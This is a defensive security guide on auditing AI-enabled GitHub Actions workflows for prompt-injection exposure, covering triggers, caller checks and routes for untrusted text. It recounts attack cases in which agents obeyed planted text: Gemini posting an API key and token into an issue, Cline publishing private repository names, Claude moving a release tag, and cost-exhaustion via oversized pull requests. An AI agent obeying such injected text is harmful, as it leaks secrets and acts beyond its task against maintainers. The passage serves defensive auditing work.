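# Auditing AI-enabled CI/CD workflows for prompt-injection exposure

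## What is an AI-enabled workflow, and how can a stranger's text steer it?

An AI-enabled workflow is an automated process in a software project with at least one step that calls a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Projects use these workflows to sort bug reports, comment on proposed code changes and repair failing tests. They often run on the same platform that builds and releases the project's software, and they often hold credentials for changing the project. Anyone on the internet can file a bug report with a public project, so a stranger's words can reach a model that acts with the project's authority.

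### Continuous integration and GitHub Actions

Programmers who work together keep their code in a repository, a shared store that also records every past change. GitHub's *Continuous integration* defines continuous integration (CI) as frequently committing code to the repository, so that programmers find errors while there is little new code to search. After each change, a server builds the program and runs its tests. Continuous delivery keeps a tested version ready for release, and continuous deployment, described in GitHub's *Continuous deployment*, also publishes the update automatically. The whole process is called CI/CD.

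GitHub Actions is the CI/CD platform run by GitHub, a company that hosts code repositories. A workflow is a file in the repository's `.github/workflows` directory. It starts on a trigger, such as a new issue (a bug report or request), a comment, a proposed change, or a scheduled time. Each workflow has one or more jobs, and each job is a set of steps that run on a runner, usually a fresh virtual machine. A step either runs a shell script (a series of commands for the operating system) or calls an action, a reusable component that somebody outside the project may have written.

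Jobs often need credentials. Maintainers store passwords and keys as secrets in the repository's settings, and a workflow refers to them by name. GitHub also creates a credential called GITHUB_TOKEN at the start of every job, so maintainers don't need to store it. The token works only in the repository that contains the workflow, and it expires when the job finishes.

An outsider doesn't have permission to push changes, which means writing them directly to the repository. Instead, they edit their own copy, called a fork, and ask the maintainers to merge the edits by opening a pull request.

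### A small workflow, line by line

The workflow below adds the label "triage" to every new issue. It is a shortened version of an example from a GitHub tutorial and uses no AI.

```yaml
name: Label new issues
on:
  issues:
    types:
      - opened
permissions:
  issues: write
jobs:
  add_label:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - env:
          GH_REPO: ${{ github.repository }}
          ISSUE: ${{ github.event.issue.number }}
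          GH_TOKEN: ${{ secrets.GITHUB_TOKEN }}
        run: gh issue edit "$ISSUE" --add-label triage
```

The `name` line is only a title. The `on` block starts the workflow when someone opens an issue. The `permissions` block lets the job's token change issues and lists no other permission. The workflow has one job, `add_label`, and `runs-on` selects a Linux machine to run it.

The job has one step. Its `env` block sets environment variables, which are named values that programs on the runner can read. GitHub replaces each expression in double braces with its value, here the repository's name, the new issue's number and the token. The `run` line then calls `gh`, GitHub's command-line program, which uses the token to add the label. A step that uses an action instead has a `uses` line with the action's name and version.

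Any GitHub user can start this workflow on a public repository, and its token has write access. According to GitHub's *Compromised runners*, a workflow started by a fork pull request through the `pull_request` trigger has read-only permissions and no secrets, but runs started by issues and comments are not restricted this way. The example is still harmless. The job takes only the issue number, which GitHub assigns, and not the title or body, so it applies the same label whatever the stranger writes.

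### What changes when a step calls a model

Suppose the maintainers want to label the issue as "bug", "question" or "documentation". A language model is much better at this than a fixed script, so they add a step that sends the issue's title and body to a model and asks it to choose. The stranger's text now influences what the job does. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) takes its main example from a labelling workflow like this one, in the repository of OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

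How much the model controls depends on how the maintainers connect it. In a plain model call, the model takes in text and returns text, and an ordinary script does the rest. In an agent, the model can also use tools. It outputs a request to run a command, open a file or post a comment, and the surrounding program carries out the request and returns the result. This repeats until the task is done. Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 published actions that looked AI-related and classed 160 as agentic and 572 as plain model wrappers. The remaining 301 called no language model. These counts don't show how many projects use each kind.

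In a Prompt-to-Agent flow, outside text reaches an agent's prompt and directly steers how the agent uses its tools. In a Prompt-to-Script flow, outside text shapes the model's answer, and a later script acts on that answer. A plain model call is therefore safer than an agent only to the extent that the script handles the answer safely.

GitHub has since built the agent design into the platform. With GitHub Agentic Workflows, in public preview, maintainers write the task in ordinary prose under a block of settings, and a compiler turns the file into a normal workflow. GitHub lists triaging and labelling issues among the uses. The instructions can be long. In *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows*, Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues (2026) found a median of 556.5 words in 1,248 such files. In a hand-labelled sample, 9.4% of the files contained explicit instructions against prompt injection.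 They coded only the prose, so that figure excludes protections in the settings block.

### Prompt injection

A prompt is the text a program sends to a model. In the labelling job, the prompt contains the maintainers' request and the stranger's issue. Prompt injection means placing text in material a model reads so that the model treats it as instructions. The stranger might write a plausible bug report and add a sentence below it asking for a particular label. If the model has tools, the stranger might ask it to post the job's token in a public comment.

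In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", traces the problem to how models take in text. Everything in the prompt becomes one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, and the model cannot reliably weigh an instruction by its source. Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to say something its maker forbids. Developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model vendor, even though it puts their own data at risk.

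Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack that smuggles commands into a database through a web form. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns against relying on that comparison. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's values separately so that the database engine can never run a value as a command. A language model has no equivalent safeguard, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, and nothing in that operation separates data from instructions. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the vulnerability and describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component with privileges that somebody with fewer privileges can induce it to misuse.

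Developers try to mark the boundary by putting outside text between delimiters, adding a warning, or relying on the role tags that label text in a chat model's input as coming from the user, a tool and so on. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls these useful engineering practices that fall short of a hard security boundary.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) offer an explanation for why the tags are so weak. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which tag surrounded a passage. Because the words were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. But when a text's style and tag disagreed, the classifier mostly picked the role the text sounded like. Inside the model, sounding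 like the user had much the same effect as carrying the user's tag. Role confusion, as measured by the classifier, also predicted whether attacks succeeded. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the least role confusion to 70% in the group with the most.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented in models that represent instructions and data in the same space without enforced separation. The proof does not establish how often a given attack will work on a given model, which has to be tested by experiment.

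### How this differs from script injection

GitHub workflows were vulnerable to injection before they used AI models. GitHub's *Script injections* gives the example of a step that checks a pull request's title by pasting it between quotation marks in a shell script. GitHub inserts the title before the shell reads the script. If the title contains a quotation mark, the quoted string ends early and the shell can run the rest of the title as a command. For the attack to work, the attacker has to write text that the shell can parse at the exact spot where GitHub inserts it.

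To prevent this, the *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, recommends passing outside values through environment variables, as the labelling workflow does with the issue number. A script that quotes the variable properly treats its content as a plain value, whatever characters it contains.

None of this protects a prompt. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker can steer a model by influencing meaning, without writing valid code, so an ordinary paragraph of English is enough. Moving the issue body into an environment variable makes it safe for the shell, but the same words still reach the model. Filtering for suspicious phrases also does little because, as David C notes, an attacker can rephrase a request in endless ways.

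### Willison's three conditions

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test of whether prompt injection can lead to data theft. An agent is at risk when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft.

When the labelling job uses a plain model call, the model receives the untrusted issue and the maintainers' request, but no secrets. Its answer goes to a script that applies a label. If the script handles the answer safely, a hostile issue can do little more than get itself the wrong label.

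If the same job runs an agent with an unrestricted shell, all three conditions hold, even though the maintainers only wanted the issue labeled. Even in a public repository, the job's token and the key it uses to pay for the model are secret. According to GitHub's documentation on compromised runners, any command in a job can read a secret stored in an environment variable and send data to an outside server. The agent could also leak the secret in a comment on the issue.

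The test covers only theft. For *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) ran attacks against real workflows in temporary GitHub repositories. In one attack, a reviewing agent passed over a security flaw in a pull request, and the attacker needed no stolen credential. The paper therefore goes too far when it calls the trifecta the precondition for prompt injection attacks. OWASP's wording fits workflows better because it locates the risk where untrusted users can trigger an AI assistant whose workflow has secrets or a token with write permission, and it names unauthorized actions as well as leaked secrets. Wang and colleagues cite two precedents in practice, the PromptPwnd disclosure by the security company Aikido and the compromise of the coding tool Cline, which began with text in an issue.

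### How common these workflows are

In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues searched GitHub for workflow files that mention the main vendors' actions. They found about 30,300 files for Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 for OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 for Google's Gemini CLI Action.

For *GHAgentCI*, Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues (2026) searched the workflow-file histories of about 197,000 active repositories, chosen without regard to AI. They found agent workflows in 6,345 repositories, roughly 3%, and 4,598 still had one in early October 2026. Some of these files only configure GitHub's Copilot agent and do not start it. Among repositories less than a year old, the share was 7.9%. The researchers inferred from the files that 38.4% of the current workflows review code changes and 34.4% do triage. Both tasks require reading what other people submit.

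Their data suggest that searching by action name increasingly undercounts agent workflows. Dedicated vendor actions fell from 73.9% of new agent workflows in the second quarter of 2025 to 42.1% in the third quarter of 2026. A growing share call an agent from a shell command or come from GitHub Agentic Workflows. An estimated 44% of repositories that adopt an agent workflow have no detectable one a year later.

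### The assumed attacker

Throughout this report, the attacker is an outsider with an ordinary GitHub account. They can open issues, write comments and send pull requests from a fork. They cannot push to the repository, edit its workflow files or settings, or look up its secrets, so they have to rely on what the maintainers' own automation does in response to a stranger's input. Isbarov et al. and Wang et al. both assume this kind of attacker, and both assume that GitHub itself, the runners and the model provider are trustworthy.

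Isbarov and colleagues add the condition that no maintainer has to approve the run beforehand. Withholding approval stops the attack because the agent never starts. Approving the run exposes the project again, so the protection depends on how carefully the maintainer reads the submission first.

An auditor therefore checks who can start a job that calls a model, what outside text the model reads, and whether the model reliably refuses instructions in that text. The auditor also checks which tools and credentials are within reach, what later steps do with the output, and whether the maintainers have pinned the code the job runs.

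## Which jobs call a model, and who can start them?

The auditor first lists every job in the repository that calls a model. For each job, the auditor works out who can start it and which credentials GitHub gives that run. The list has to include jobs that only maintainers can start, because those jobs may still read text written by strangers.

### Making the inventory

*Agentic Actions Auditor*, a set of audit instructions from the security company Trail of Bits, has Claude Code start with the `.yml` and `.yaml` files in `.github/workflows`. Claude Code compares the `uses` line of each step, ignoring the version after the `@` sign, with five action names: `anthropics/claude-code-action`, `openai/codex-action`, `google-github-actions/run-gemini-cli`, Google's older `google-gemini/gemini-cli-action`, and GitHub's `actions/ai-inference`. For each match, it records the file, job, step and full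 reference.

Those five names are a starting point. Wang and colleagues list ten AI actions that each appear in at least 100 workflows, and six of the ten are missing from the Trail of Bits list. The six, which include Anthropic's `claude-code-base-action` and an action that runs GitHub's Copilot from the command line, account for about 1,100 workflow references. It is safer to read every `uses` line and look up any action whose purpose isn't obvious.

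A search of `uses` lines also misses agents started by shell scripts, which Ogenrwot and colleagues found to be a growing share. A `run` step can install and call Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI or Cline. The auditor should search the `run` blocks, and any scripts they call, for the names of these programs. Names of provider keys, such as `GEMINI_API_KEY`, are another clue. GitHub's inference action can work without a provider key, so it is also worth searching for `models: read`, the permission granted in GitHub's template for that action.

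Some workflows run an agent indirectly, through a composite action (several steps bundled into one action) or a reusable workflow (a whole workflow that another one calls). In both cases the calling file may show a single `uses` line with no mention of AI. The Trail of Bits method follows these references only one level deep and logs anything deeper as unresolved. An auditor should trace the deeper references until none are unresolved. A reusable workflow receives the event that started its caller, so the caller's triggers are the ones to check.

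GitHub Agentic Workflows need an entry too. GitHub moved the product out of public preview on October 28, 2026 (Rojas, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, 2026). The auditor needs both the Markdown file that holds the instructions and the compiled YAML file that GitHub runs. The agent has read-only access by default, and separate jobs handle writes (InfoQ, *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls*, 2026). These protections do not cover write permissions that maintainers grant directly or custom jobs they add.

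A search of workflow files won't find a bot that the maintainers installed as a GitHub App, because such a bot can run on its vendor's servers and leave no file in the repository. The auditor has to check the list of installed apps in the repository's and organization's settings, and see which bot accounts have recently posted comments. Searching only the default branch can also miss workflows, because GitHub runs `push` workflows from unmerged branches.

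### What each trigger allows

Slashdot's *Python Devs Document 'De-fanging Dangerous Triggers In GitHub Actions'* (2026) quotes two security developers at the Python Software Foundation, who warn that a few triggers let a stranger start a workflow that may have access to secrets. The table below lists the triggers that matter most for jobs that call a model. It follows GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*, with the rule changes of 2025 and 2026 added.

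| Trigger | Who can cause a run | Whose version of the workflow runs | Secrets and write token |
|---|---|---|---|
| `issues` | Anyone who can open an issue | Default branch | Available |
| `issue_comment` | Anyone who can comment on an issue or pull request | Default branch | Available |
| `pull_request` | Anyone with a fork, sometimes after approval | The pull request's merge commit | Forks get no secrets and a read-only token |
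| `pull_request_target` | Anyone with a fork, if the repository allows the trigger | Default branch | Available, even for forks |
| `workflow_run` | Anyone who can start the earlier workflow | Default branch | Available, even if the earlier workflow had none |
| `schedule` | Nobody directly; it runs at set times | Default branch | Available |
| `workflow_dispatch` | Users with write access | The branch or tag they choose | Available |

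"Available" means that the job can have them. Whether the token can write depends on the `permissions` block or, if there is none, on the repository's default. GitHub made that default read-only in February 2023, but only for new organizations and repositories (Houwing, 2026, *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows*). In an older project, a workflow with no `permissions` block may still have a token that can write almost anywhere in the repository.

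A comment in the main conversation of a pull request starts `issue_comment` workflows, which can have secrets. A comment on a line of the proposed code starts `pull_request_review_comment` workflows, and GitHub withholds secrets from these when the pull request comes from a fork. An auditor who reads "runs on pull request comments" in a project's documentation has to check which trigger that refers to.

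### Pull requests from forks

Under `pull_request`, GitHub takes the workflow file from the merge of the project's code and the outsider's changes. The outsider can therefore edit the workflow in their own pull request, and even delete a caller check. The project is protected because the run has no secrets and its token is read-only.

The same restriction breaks many AI reviewers, because the model's API key is usually stored as a secret. Isbarov and colleagues changed the trigger of Google's reviewer from `pull_request` to `pull_request_target` for this reason, an option Google documents with a security warning. They left their Claude and Codex reviewers on `pull_request`. Results from those two may not apply to fork pull requests in a project that stores its model key as a repository secret, because a fork's run would not receive the key.

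GitHub added `pull_request_target` in 2020 so that maintainers could automatically label and comment on pull requests from forks. A workflow with this trigger starts when an outsider opens or updates a pull request, and it can access the project's secrets. GitHub has tightened the trigger's rules several times since late 2025.

The first change took effect on December 8, 2025. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) explains that the workflow file now always comes from the default branch. Before that, an attacker could aim a pull request at an old branch that contained a vulnerable workflow, even if the maintainers had fixed it on the default branch.

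In June 2026, GitHub (2026) released version 7 of `actions/checkout`, the action that downloads a repository's code onto the runner. It blocks the usual ways of fetching a fork's code in workflows triggered by `pull_request_target`. According to The Hacker News (2026), it checks for the fork's repository name, the pull request's standard references, and the hashes of its latest or merge commit. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* notes that other ways of retrieving and running untrusted code still work. The change also does little against prompt injection, since a model can read a hostile pull request description even if the workflow never checks out the fork's code.

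GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announced the largest change. From that date, GitHub's policy is to block the trigger in all public repositories unless maintainers explicitly allow it. The policy does not affect private or internal repositories, or GitHub Enterprise Server, the self-hosted version. GitHub postponed the date once, from November 2. Maintainers can exempt individual workflow files, and AI reviewers that need a model key are obvious candidates. The auditor should therefore check the repository's Actions policies and recent runs to see whether a given workflow still starts.

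### Jobs that start after another workflow

A `workflow_run` workflow starts when GitHub requests or completes a run of another workflow. It can have secrets and a write token even if the first workflow had neither. Projects use it, for example, to have an agent repair the code after a test run fails.

Isbarov and colleagues tried to attack such a repair workflow, following a suggestion from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their pull request added a test that fails with a planted error message, which reaches Claude because the workflow passes it the raw test logs. The message contained an instruction to move the release tag `v1.0.0` to a new, unreviewed commit, presented as a routine deployment step. Moving the tag would give attacker-influenced code to anyone who installs the software by that tag.

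The attack worked in all five runs when the researchers sent the pull request from the repository owner's account, but the job never ran when they sent it from an outside account's fork. The workflow checks the event data for a list of pull requests, which GitHub leaves empty for forks. The researchers dropped the attack from their results because only someone with push access could carry it out.

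The paper describes this as GitHub blocking the event for forks, which is too broad. The paper's own account shows that GitHub skipped the job because of the condition in the workflow file. A repair workflow without that condition could start after a fork's test run, with secrets available. The auditor should find the specific condition that stops outsiders and, where possible, confirm that it works by sending a harmless pull request from an account with no access to the project. A test from a maintainer's account can give the wrong result.

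### Scheduled and manual jobs

Many scheduled jobs collect whatever has arrived since the last run, so people outside the project can supply input to a job they cannot start. Google's example workflow for scheduled triage put the titles and bodies of the issues it listed into Gemini's prompt. An attacker only had to open an issue and wait for the next run. GitHub allows scheduled runs as often as every five minutes. Wang and colleagues reported the workflow to Google, which has since changed the example, but they found more than 100 workflows that had adopted it or a close variant.

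Checking the caller's access is of little use for scheduled runs. GitHub records a user, called the actor, for every run. For a scheduled run, the actor can be the person who last changed the schedule or the default branch, normally a maintainer. The check then passes every time, no matter who wrote the issues.

Manual jobs have a similar gap. By default, anyone with write access can start a `workflow_dispatch` workflow, and GitHub (2026) suggests limiting sensitive ones to maintainers. But if a maintainer starts the job to summarize a stranger's issue, the stranger's text still reaches the model. Another workflow can also start the job. GitHub normally ignores events that a job causes with its GITHUB_TOKEN, but it makes an exception for `workflow_dispatch`, so the auditor should search the other workflows for commands that dispatch this one.

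### The equivalent on GitLab

GitLab, another code-hosting platform, defines pipelines in `.gitlab-ci.yml`. It calls a pull request a merge request, and the nearest equivalent of `pull_request` is a pipeline that runs on `merge_request_event`. Isbarov and colleagues built their own pipeline of this kind, which runs Claude Code with a GitLab token in the job's environment, and two of their attacks worked on it. They did not test GitLab Duo, the company's own AI product. An auditor can't assume that GitHub's rules about forks, secrets and approval apply to GitLab, and has to check the GitLab project's settings separately.

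### Caller checks and how they fail

A caller check limits which accounts can trigger the step that calls the model. The action can provide this check, or the maintainers can add it in the workflow file or the repository's settings.

By default, the Claude and Codex actions run only for users with write access. Maintainers can relax this with a list of users, called `allowed_non_write_users` in Anthropic's action and `allow-users` in OpenAI's. An asterisk in either list admits everyone. Triage workflows often need this because most people who report bugs don't have write access, and the default check would skip their issues. Anthropic's example triage workflow, which Isbarov and colleagues used unchanged, admits all users. So did the labelling workflow in OpenAI's Codex repository. A project that copied a vendor's example may therefore admit everyone without anyone having considered it. Trail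 of Bits rates an asterisk as a minor finding on its own, but as a serious one if outside text also reaches the agent.

Both actions have separate lists for bots. A bot's name shows which account posted a message, but not who wrote it. For example, an approved bot might copy a user's error report into a new issue. The auditor should check what text each approved bot copies from others, and should give a wildcard in the bot list the same attention as one in the user list.

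Maintainers can also write a condition in the workflow file. GitHub labels the author of each issue, comment or pull request with their relationship to the project, in a field called `author_association`. The job below runs only if a member of the organization writes a comment that mentions the bot:

```yaml
on:
  issue_comment:
    types: [created]
jobs:
  reply:
    if: >-
      contains(github.event.comment.body, '@helper') &&
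      github.event.comment.author_association == 'MEMBER'
```

Without the last line, anyone who can comment could start the job. Isbarov and colleagues found this gap in an example workflow for the coding agent Cline, which responded to any comment containing "@cline". They wrote an issue requesting a list of the owner's private repositories, and made the request look like part of a routine diagnosis. Cline posted the list publicly in all five runs.

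The condition can fail in several ways. `MEMBER` covers everyone in the organization, which may be thousands of people in a large company. `CONTRIBUTOR` is much weaker, because anyone can earn it with a single accepted change, such as a corrected typo. The condition may also check the wrong person, such as the issue's author when someone else wrote the comment. Even a correct condition checks only who started the job. If a member types "@helper" under a stranger's issue and the agent reads the whole thread, the check passes and the model receives the stranger's instructions.

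Some projects run the model only after a maintainer adds a label such as "safe to review". The label covers only the text the maintainer read, and an author can later edit the issue or push new commits to the pull request. If the workflow runs again after each update and checks only that the label is still there, the new text reaches the model without review. A job that fetches the issue when it runs, instead of using the text in the original event, may also get a later version than the one the maintainer approved. To prevent this, the workflow can remove the label after every change or compare the content with the reviewed version.

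A label is also only as trustworthy as the accounts that can add it. If an AI triage job can apply "safe to review", malicious text in an issue might cause the model to apply that label to the issue. If the job uses its GITHUB_TOKEN, GitHub's rule against loops stops the label from starting another workflow. The rule doesn't apply if the job uses a personal access token or an app's credential.

GitHub can also hold a workflow run from a fork until a maintainer approves it. GitHub (2021) introduced this for first-time contributors and made each approval valid for one commit, so new code needs a new approval. But a pull request's title and description are not part of the commit, so an outsider can change them without pushing anything, and a reviewing agent may read them.

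Run approval does not cover every trigger either. The Hacker News notes that workflows using `pull_request_target` start without it. *Security Update*, from the cloud infrastructure company Cloud Posse, describes how the company's team wrongly assumed that approval protected such a workflow. Fork-run approval also does not apply to workflows triggered by issues or ordinary comments. TechRepublic reports that in August 2026 GitHub began holding runs that look suspicious until the repository's owner approves them. This is a useful backstop, but maintainers don't control which runs GitHub considers suspicious.

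Since June 2026, maintainers have also been able to set rules outside the workflow file. GitHub (2026) introduced these rules, called workflow execution protections, as a public preview. One kind limits which users, roles or apps can start workflows, and another limits which triggers can. GitHub checks both before the run begins, so a mistake in a single workflow file cannot override them. The rules also have an evaluation mode, which shows maintainers what a rule would block but still lets the workflow run, so the auditor has to check that the rule is enforced.

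### How often projects have an effective check

Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 AI actions and found that only 21 (2%) offered a caller check. Excluding the 301 actions that call no model, the share is just under 3%. Of the ten most widely used actions, only Anthropic's and OpenAI's offered one.

The researchers also used a program to trace outside text through the workflow files of projects that use these actions. They found 881 workflows in which such text could reach a model and influence an agent or a later script. In 362 of them (41%), an effective check kept low-privilege users from starting the step that calls the model. The action provided a check in 335 of these workflows, and maintainers had written one into the workflow in 56; 29 had both. The program did not count an allowlist that contained a wildcard as a check.

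Most of the protection therefore came from the action rather than from anything the maintainers had written. The confirmed vulnerabilities follow a similar pattern. Claude Code Action, which checks for write access, appeared in 5,212 workflows and accounted for 13 of the 496 confirmed cases. GitHub's `ai-inference`, which has no caller check, appeared in only 795 workflows and accounted for 393. The check probably explains only part of this gap, because the two actions do different jobs and many of the vulnerable `ai-inference` workflows were copies of one flawed GitHub template.

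The 41% may also overstate how many projects are safe, because it is based on whether an outsider could start the job. A workflow that only maintainers can start would count as protected, even if they regularly run it on issues that outsiders wrote.

### The cost of letting strangers start a job

An outsider who can start a model-calling job can cost the project money without stealing anything. Isbarov and colleagues measured this by filling a pull request description to GitHub's limit of 65,536 characters, about 22,100 tokens, and using it to ask the agent for a very long answer. Claude Opus 4.7 produced 32,000 tokens, the most the workflow allowed.

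At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a single exchange would cost $0.91. The actual cost was $1.11 because Claude Code Action resends the whole conversation at each step the agent takes, so the project pays for the long description each time. When the model refused the request, the project still paid $0.32 for the input. The researchers estimate that 100 such pull requests would cost $32 to $111 and use 400 minutes of runner time. They did not run an attack on that scale, and GitHub or the model provider might slow one down.

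The attack works only if the run has the model key. Strangers can run up the project's model bill through `pull_request_target`, issues or comments, but not through `pull_request` from a fork when the key is a repository secret. Removing the agent's tools does not help, since the project still pays for the model call. The workflow has to stop the run before that call, by checking the caller or limiting input length. A length limit caps the cost of each attempt, but it also excludes long pull requests from honest contributors.

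## By what routes does outside text reach the model?

Once the auditor knows which jobs call a model and who can start them, they need to find everything the model reads. Outsiders supply issues, comments, code, commit messages, branch names and sometimes test output. Their text may be in the prompt from the start, or an agent may fetch it later with one of its tools.

Issues are the most common source in the confirmed cases. Wang and colleagues traced 429 of their 496 exploitable cases to an issue's title or body, 50 to a pull request's title or body, 24 to comments or reviews, and 18 to branch or commit data. Some cases had more than one source, so the figures add up to more than 496.

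Of the 519 workflows that the researchers' program flagged, 93 were copies of one old GitHub template that summarizes new issues, which inflates the share attributed to issues. The program also looked for outside text mainly in the event data that GitHub passes to a workflow. That data doesn't include the changed lines of a pull request, so an auditor can learn little from the counts about the main input of an AI code reviewer.

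### Event fields in the prompt

The simplest route is an expression inside the prompt itself:

```yaml
prompt: |
  Choose a label for this issue:
  ${{ github.event.issue.title }} ${{ github.event.issue.body }}
```

GitHub replaces both expressions before the action starts. The model then receives one block of text, in which the stranger's words directly follow the maintainers' request.

To find this route, the auditor starts at the action's prompt and works backwards. The input isn't always called `prompt`. OpenAI's action and GitHub's `ai-inference` can read the prompt from a file named in `prompt-file`. `ai-inference` also has a `system-prompt` input, and one widely used copy of Anthropic's action has `direct_prompt` and `custom_instructions`. If the prompt comes from a file, the auditor has to find out which step wrote the file and where that step got the text.

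An event field can carry an instruction to the model if people can write their own text in it. GitHub's warning about script injection lists such fields, and the list works for prompts too. Their names typically end in words such as `title`, `body`, `message`, `label`, `email` or `head_ref`. Some other fields, such as the issue number, can't carry an instruction.

The text may also pass through several steps before it reaches the model. One step can save the issue body as an output, a second job can read that output, and a reusable workflow can receive it under a new name. In 254 of the 496 confirmed cases, the path from the outsider's text to its final effect had more than five points, including any after the model call.

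### Whole events

Some workflows pass the entire event to the model:

```yaml
prompt: |
  Decide what to do about this event:
  ${{ toJson(github.event) }}
```

The function `toJson` turns the event into text, including every field an outsider filled in. A search for `issue.body` misses this use, although the prompt contains the issue body. For a pull request, the event also includes the description of the outsider's fork, which few maintainers would think to check. Wang and colleagues therefore count the whole event as outside text.

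GitHub also saves the event in a file on the runner. An agent that can read files outside the project's folder may be able to open this file, even if the workflow never mentions the event.

### Why an environment variable protects a shell but not a model

In the next fragment, the prompt contains no expression in double braces:

```yaml
env: { ISSUE_BODY: "${{ github.event.issue.body }}" }
with: { prompt: "Choose a label for this issue: ${ISSUE_BODY}" }
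```

The issue body still reaches the model. The action may fill in the variable's value, or the agent may print it with a command such as `echo`. Trail of Bits calls this the route that reviewers miss most often, because they look for expressions in the prompt and find none. The `env` block can also be at the top of the job or the file, far from the prompt.

Maintainers write workflows this way because it is the standard protection against script injection, and GitHub recommends it in the documentation for CodeQL, its code-analysis tool. It works for shell scripts because of the order in which things happen.

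An expression's value is inserted into the script before the shell reads it, so shell syntax in an issue's title can run as a command. Even a short field can carry a command, and GitHub Security Lab notes that a working email address can contain one.

A step that prints the title through an environment variable avoids this:

```yaml
env: { TITLE: "${{ github.event.issue.title }}" }
run: echo "$TITLE"
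```

Here the shell reads a fixed script and works out where each string begins and ends before it looks up the title and inserts it. It does not search the title for commands, so the title comes out exactly as the reporter wrote it.

A language model has no such earlier stage. By the time the model runs, the variable's name has been replaced by its value, which is the same text an expression would have inserted. An auditor should therefore accept an environment variable as a fix for a script but not as a defence for a prompt.

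### PromptPwnd and Google's gemini-cli

A workflow in Google's `gemini-cli` repository had this weakness in 2025. The repository holds the source code of Google's coding agent, and the workflow used that agent to triage new issues. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* describes how the security company Aikido found and tested the flaw.

The workflow stored the issue's title and body in two environment variables, and the prompt instructed Gemini to review them. Gemini could run four commands: `echo`, and the `gh` commands for viewing, commenting on and editing issues. The job held a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud access token, and a `GITHUB_TOKEN` with read and write access to issues and pull requests.

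Aikido tested the attack in a private copy of the repository, using test credentials. The issue began with an ordinary complaint about a login button, followed by a block of text written to look like an addition to GEMINI.md, the project's instruction file for the agent. The block contained instructions for Gemini to finish its third step and then replace the issue's body with the API key and the GitHub token. Gemini did so, and in a public repository anyone could have read them. Daelman says the same method could have exposed the Google Cloud token.

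The workflow had to let Gemini edit issues, and a command that edits an issue can also publish a secret there, so the attacker did not need a general-purpose shell. The attacker's text was also plausible because it claimed to come from a file the agent normally follows and asked for one extra step in a task already under way.

Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report. Aikido took no real Google credentials, and Daelman does not report that anyone else had used the flaw. The test showed that this combination of prompt, tools and secrets could leak the secrets. Daelman says the wider pattern affects at least five Fortune 500 companies, but gives no names or details, so that figure is hard to assess.

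The attack requires no memory from one run to the next, because the issue, the tools and the secrets were all present in a single run. CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can be turned against you* misleadingly explains the flaw by saying that models remember such messages and later interpret them as instructions.

### The September 2026 campaign against shell scripts

In a later campaign, by contrast, an environment variable would have been enough. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarizes The Register's coverage of research by the security company Radware. Radware found at least 83 malicious issues, pull requests and comments in 61 public repositories. Most appeared within 43 minutes on September 1, 2026.

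Each post contained a shell command that could run only if a workflow pasted the text directly into shell code. A repository that used environment variables properly was therefore safe, even if a new issue started many workflows. Radware found signs that the commands ran in two cases but could not tell whether the attacker had changed any code.

| | gemini-cli, 2025 | Radware campaign, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
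| What the outsider wrote | A request in English | A shell command |
| What had to act on it | A model with tools | A shell |
| Did an environment variable help? | No, the workflow already used them | Yes, if the script used it properly |
| Known result | Test secrets leaked in a private copy | Signs of execution in two cases |

The campaign is evidence that somebody was willing to post to dozens of projects in under an hour to see which workflows responded. An auditor shouldn't count the attempts on its 61 repositories as attacks on AI workflows, because they aren't evidence of prompt injection. But a project can be vulnerable to both shell injection and prompt injection. A job may handle an issue safely in its shell steps and then pass the same issue to an agent, or it may paste the model's answer into a script, which makes shell injection possible again.

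### Comments that the page does not show

The attacker in the Radware campaign put the commands inside HTML comments, a kind of note that web pages leave out when they display text. GitHub lets people write them in issues, pull requests and ordinary comments:

```markdown
The login button does nothing in Firefox.
<!-- A reader of the page does not see this line. -->
```

A person reading the issue on GitHub sees only the first line, but a workflow that takes the body from the event data passes both lines to the model. This weakens any check that depends on a maintainer reading the issue first, because a maintainer who adds a "safe to review" label may be approving instructions they never saw.

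The auditor should read the issue's raw text, for example by opening the issue for editing or fetching it with `gh`. Many projects put hidden comments in their issue templates to guide people who report bugs, so a hidden comment isn't suspicious in itself. A workflow can remove HTML comments before it calls the model, so that a maintainer who reads the rendered issue is less likely to miss text the model receives. Removing comments doesn't stop an attacker who writes visible instructions, and many triage jobs run before anyone has read the issue.

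### Diffs, commit messages and branch names

An AI code reviewer has to read the diff, the list of lines that a pull request adds and removes. A workflow can fetch it and hand it over in two steps:

```yaml
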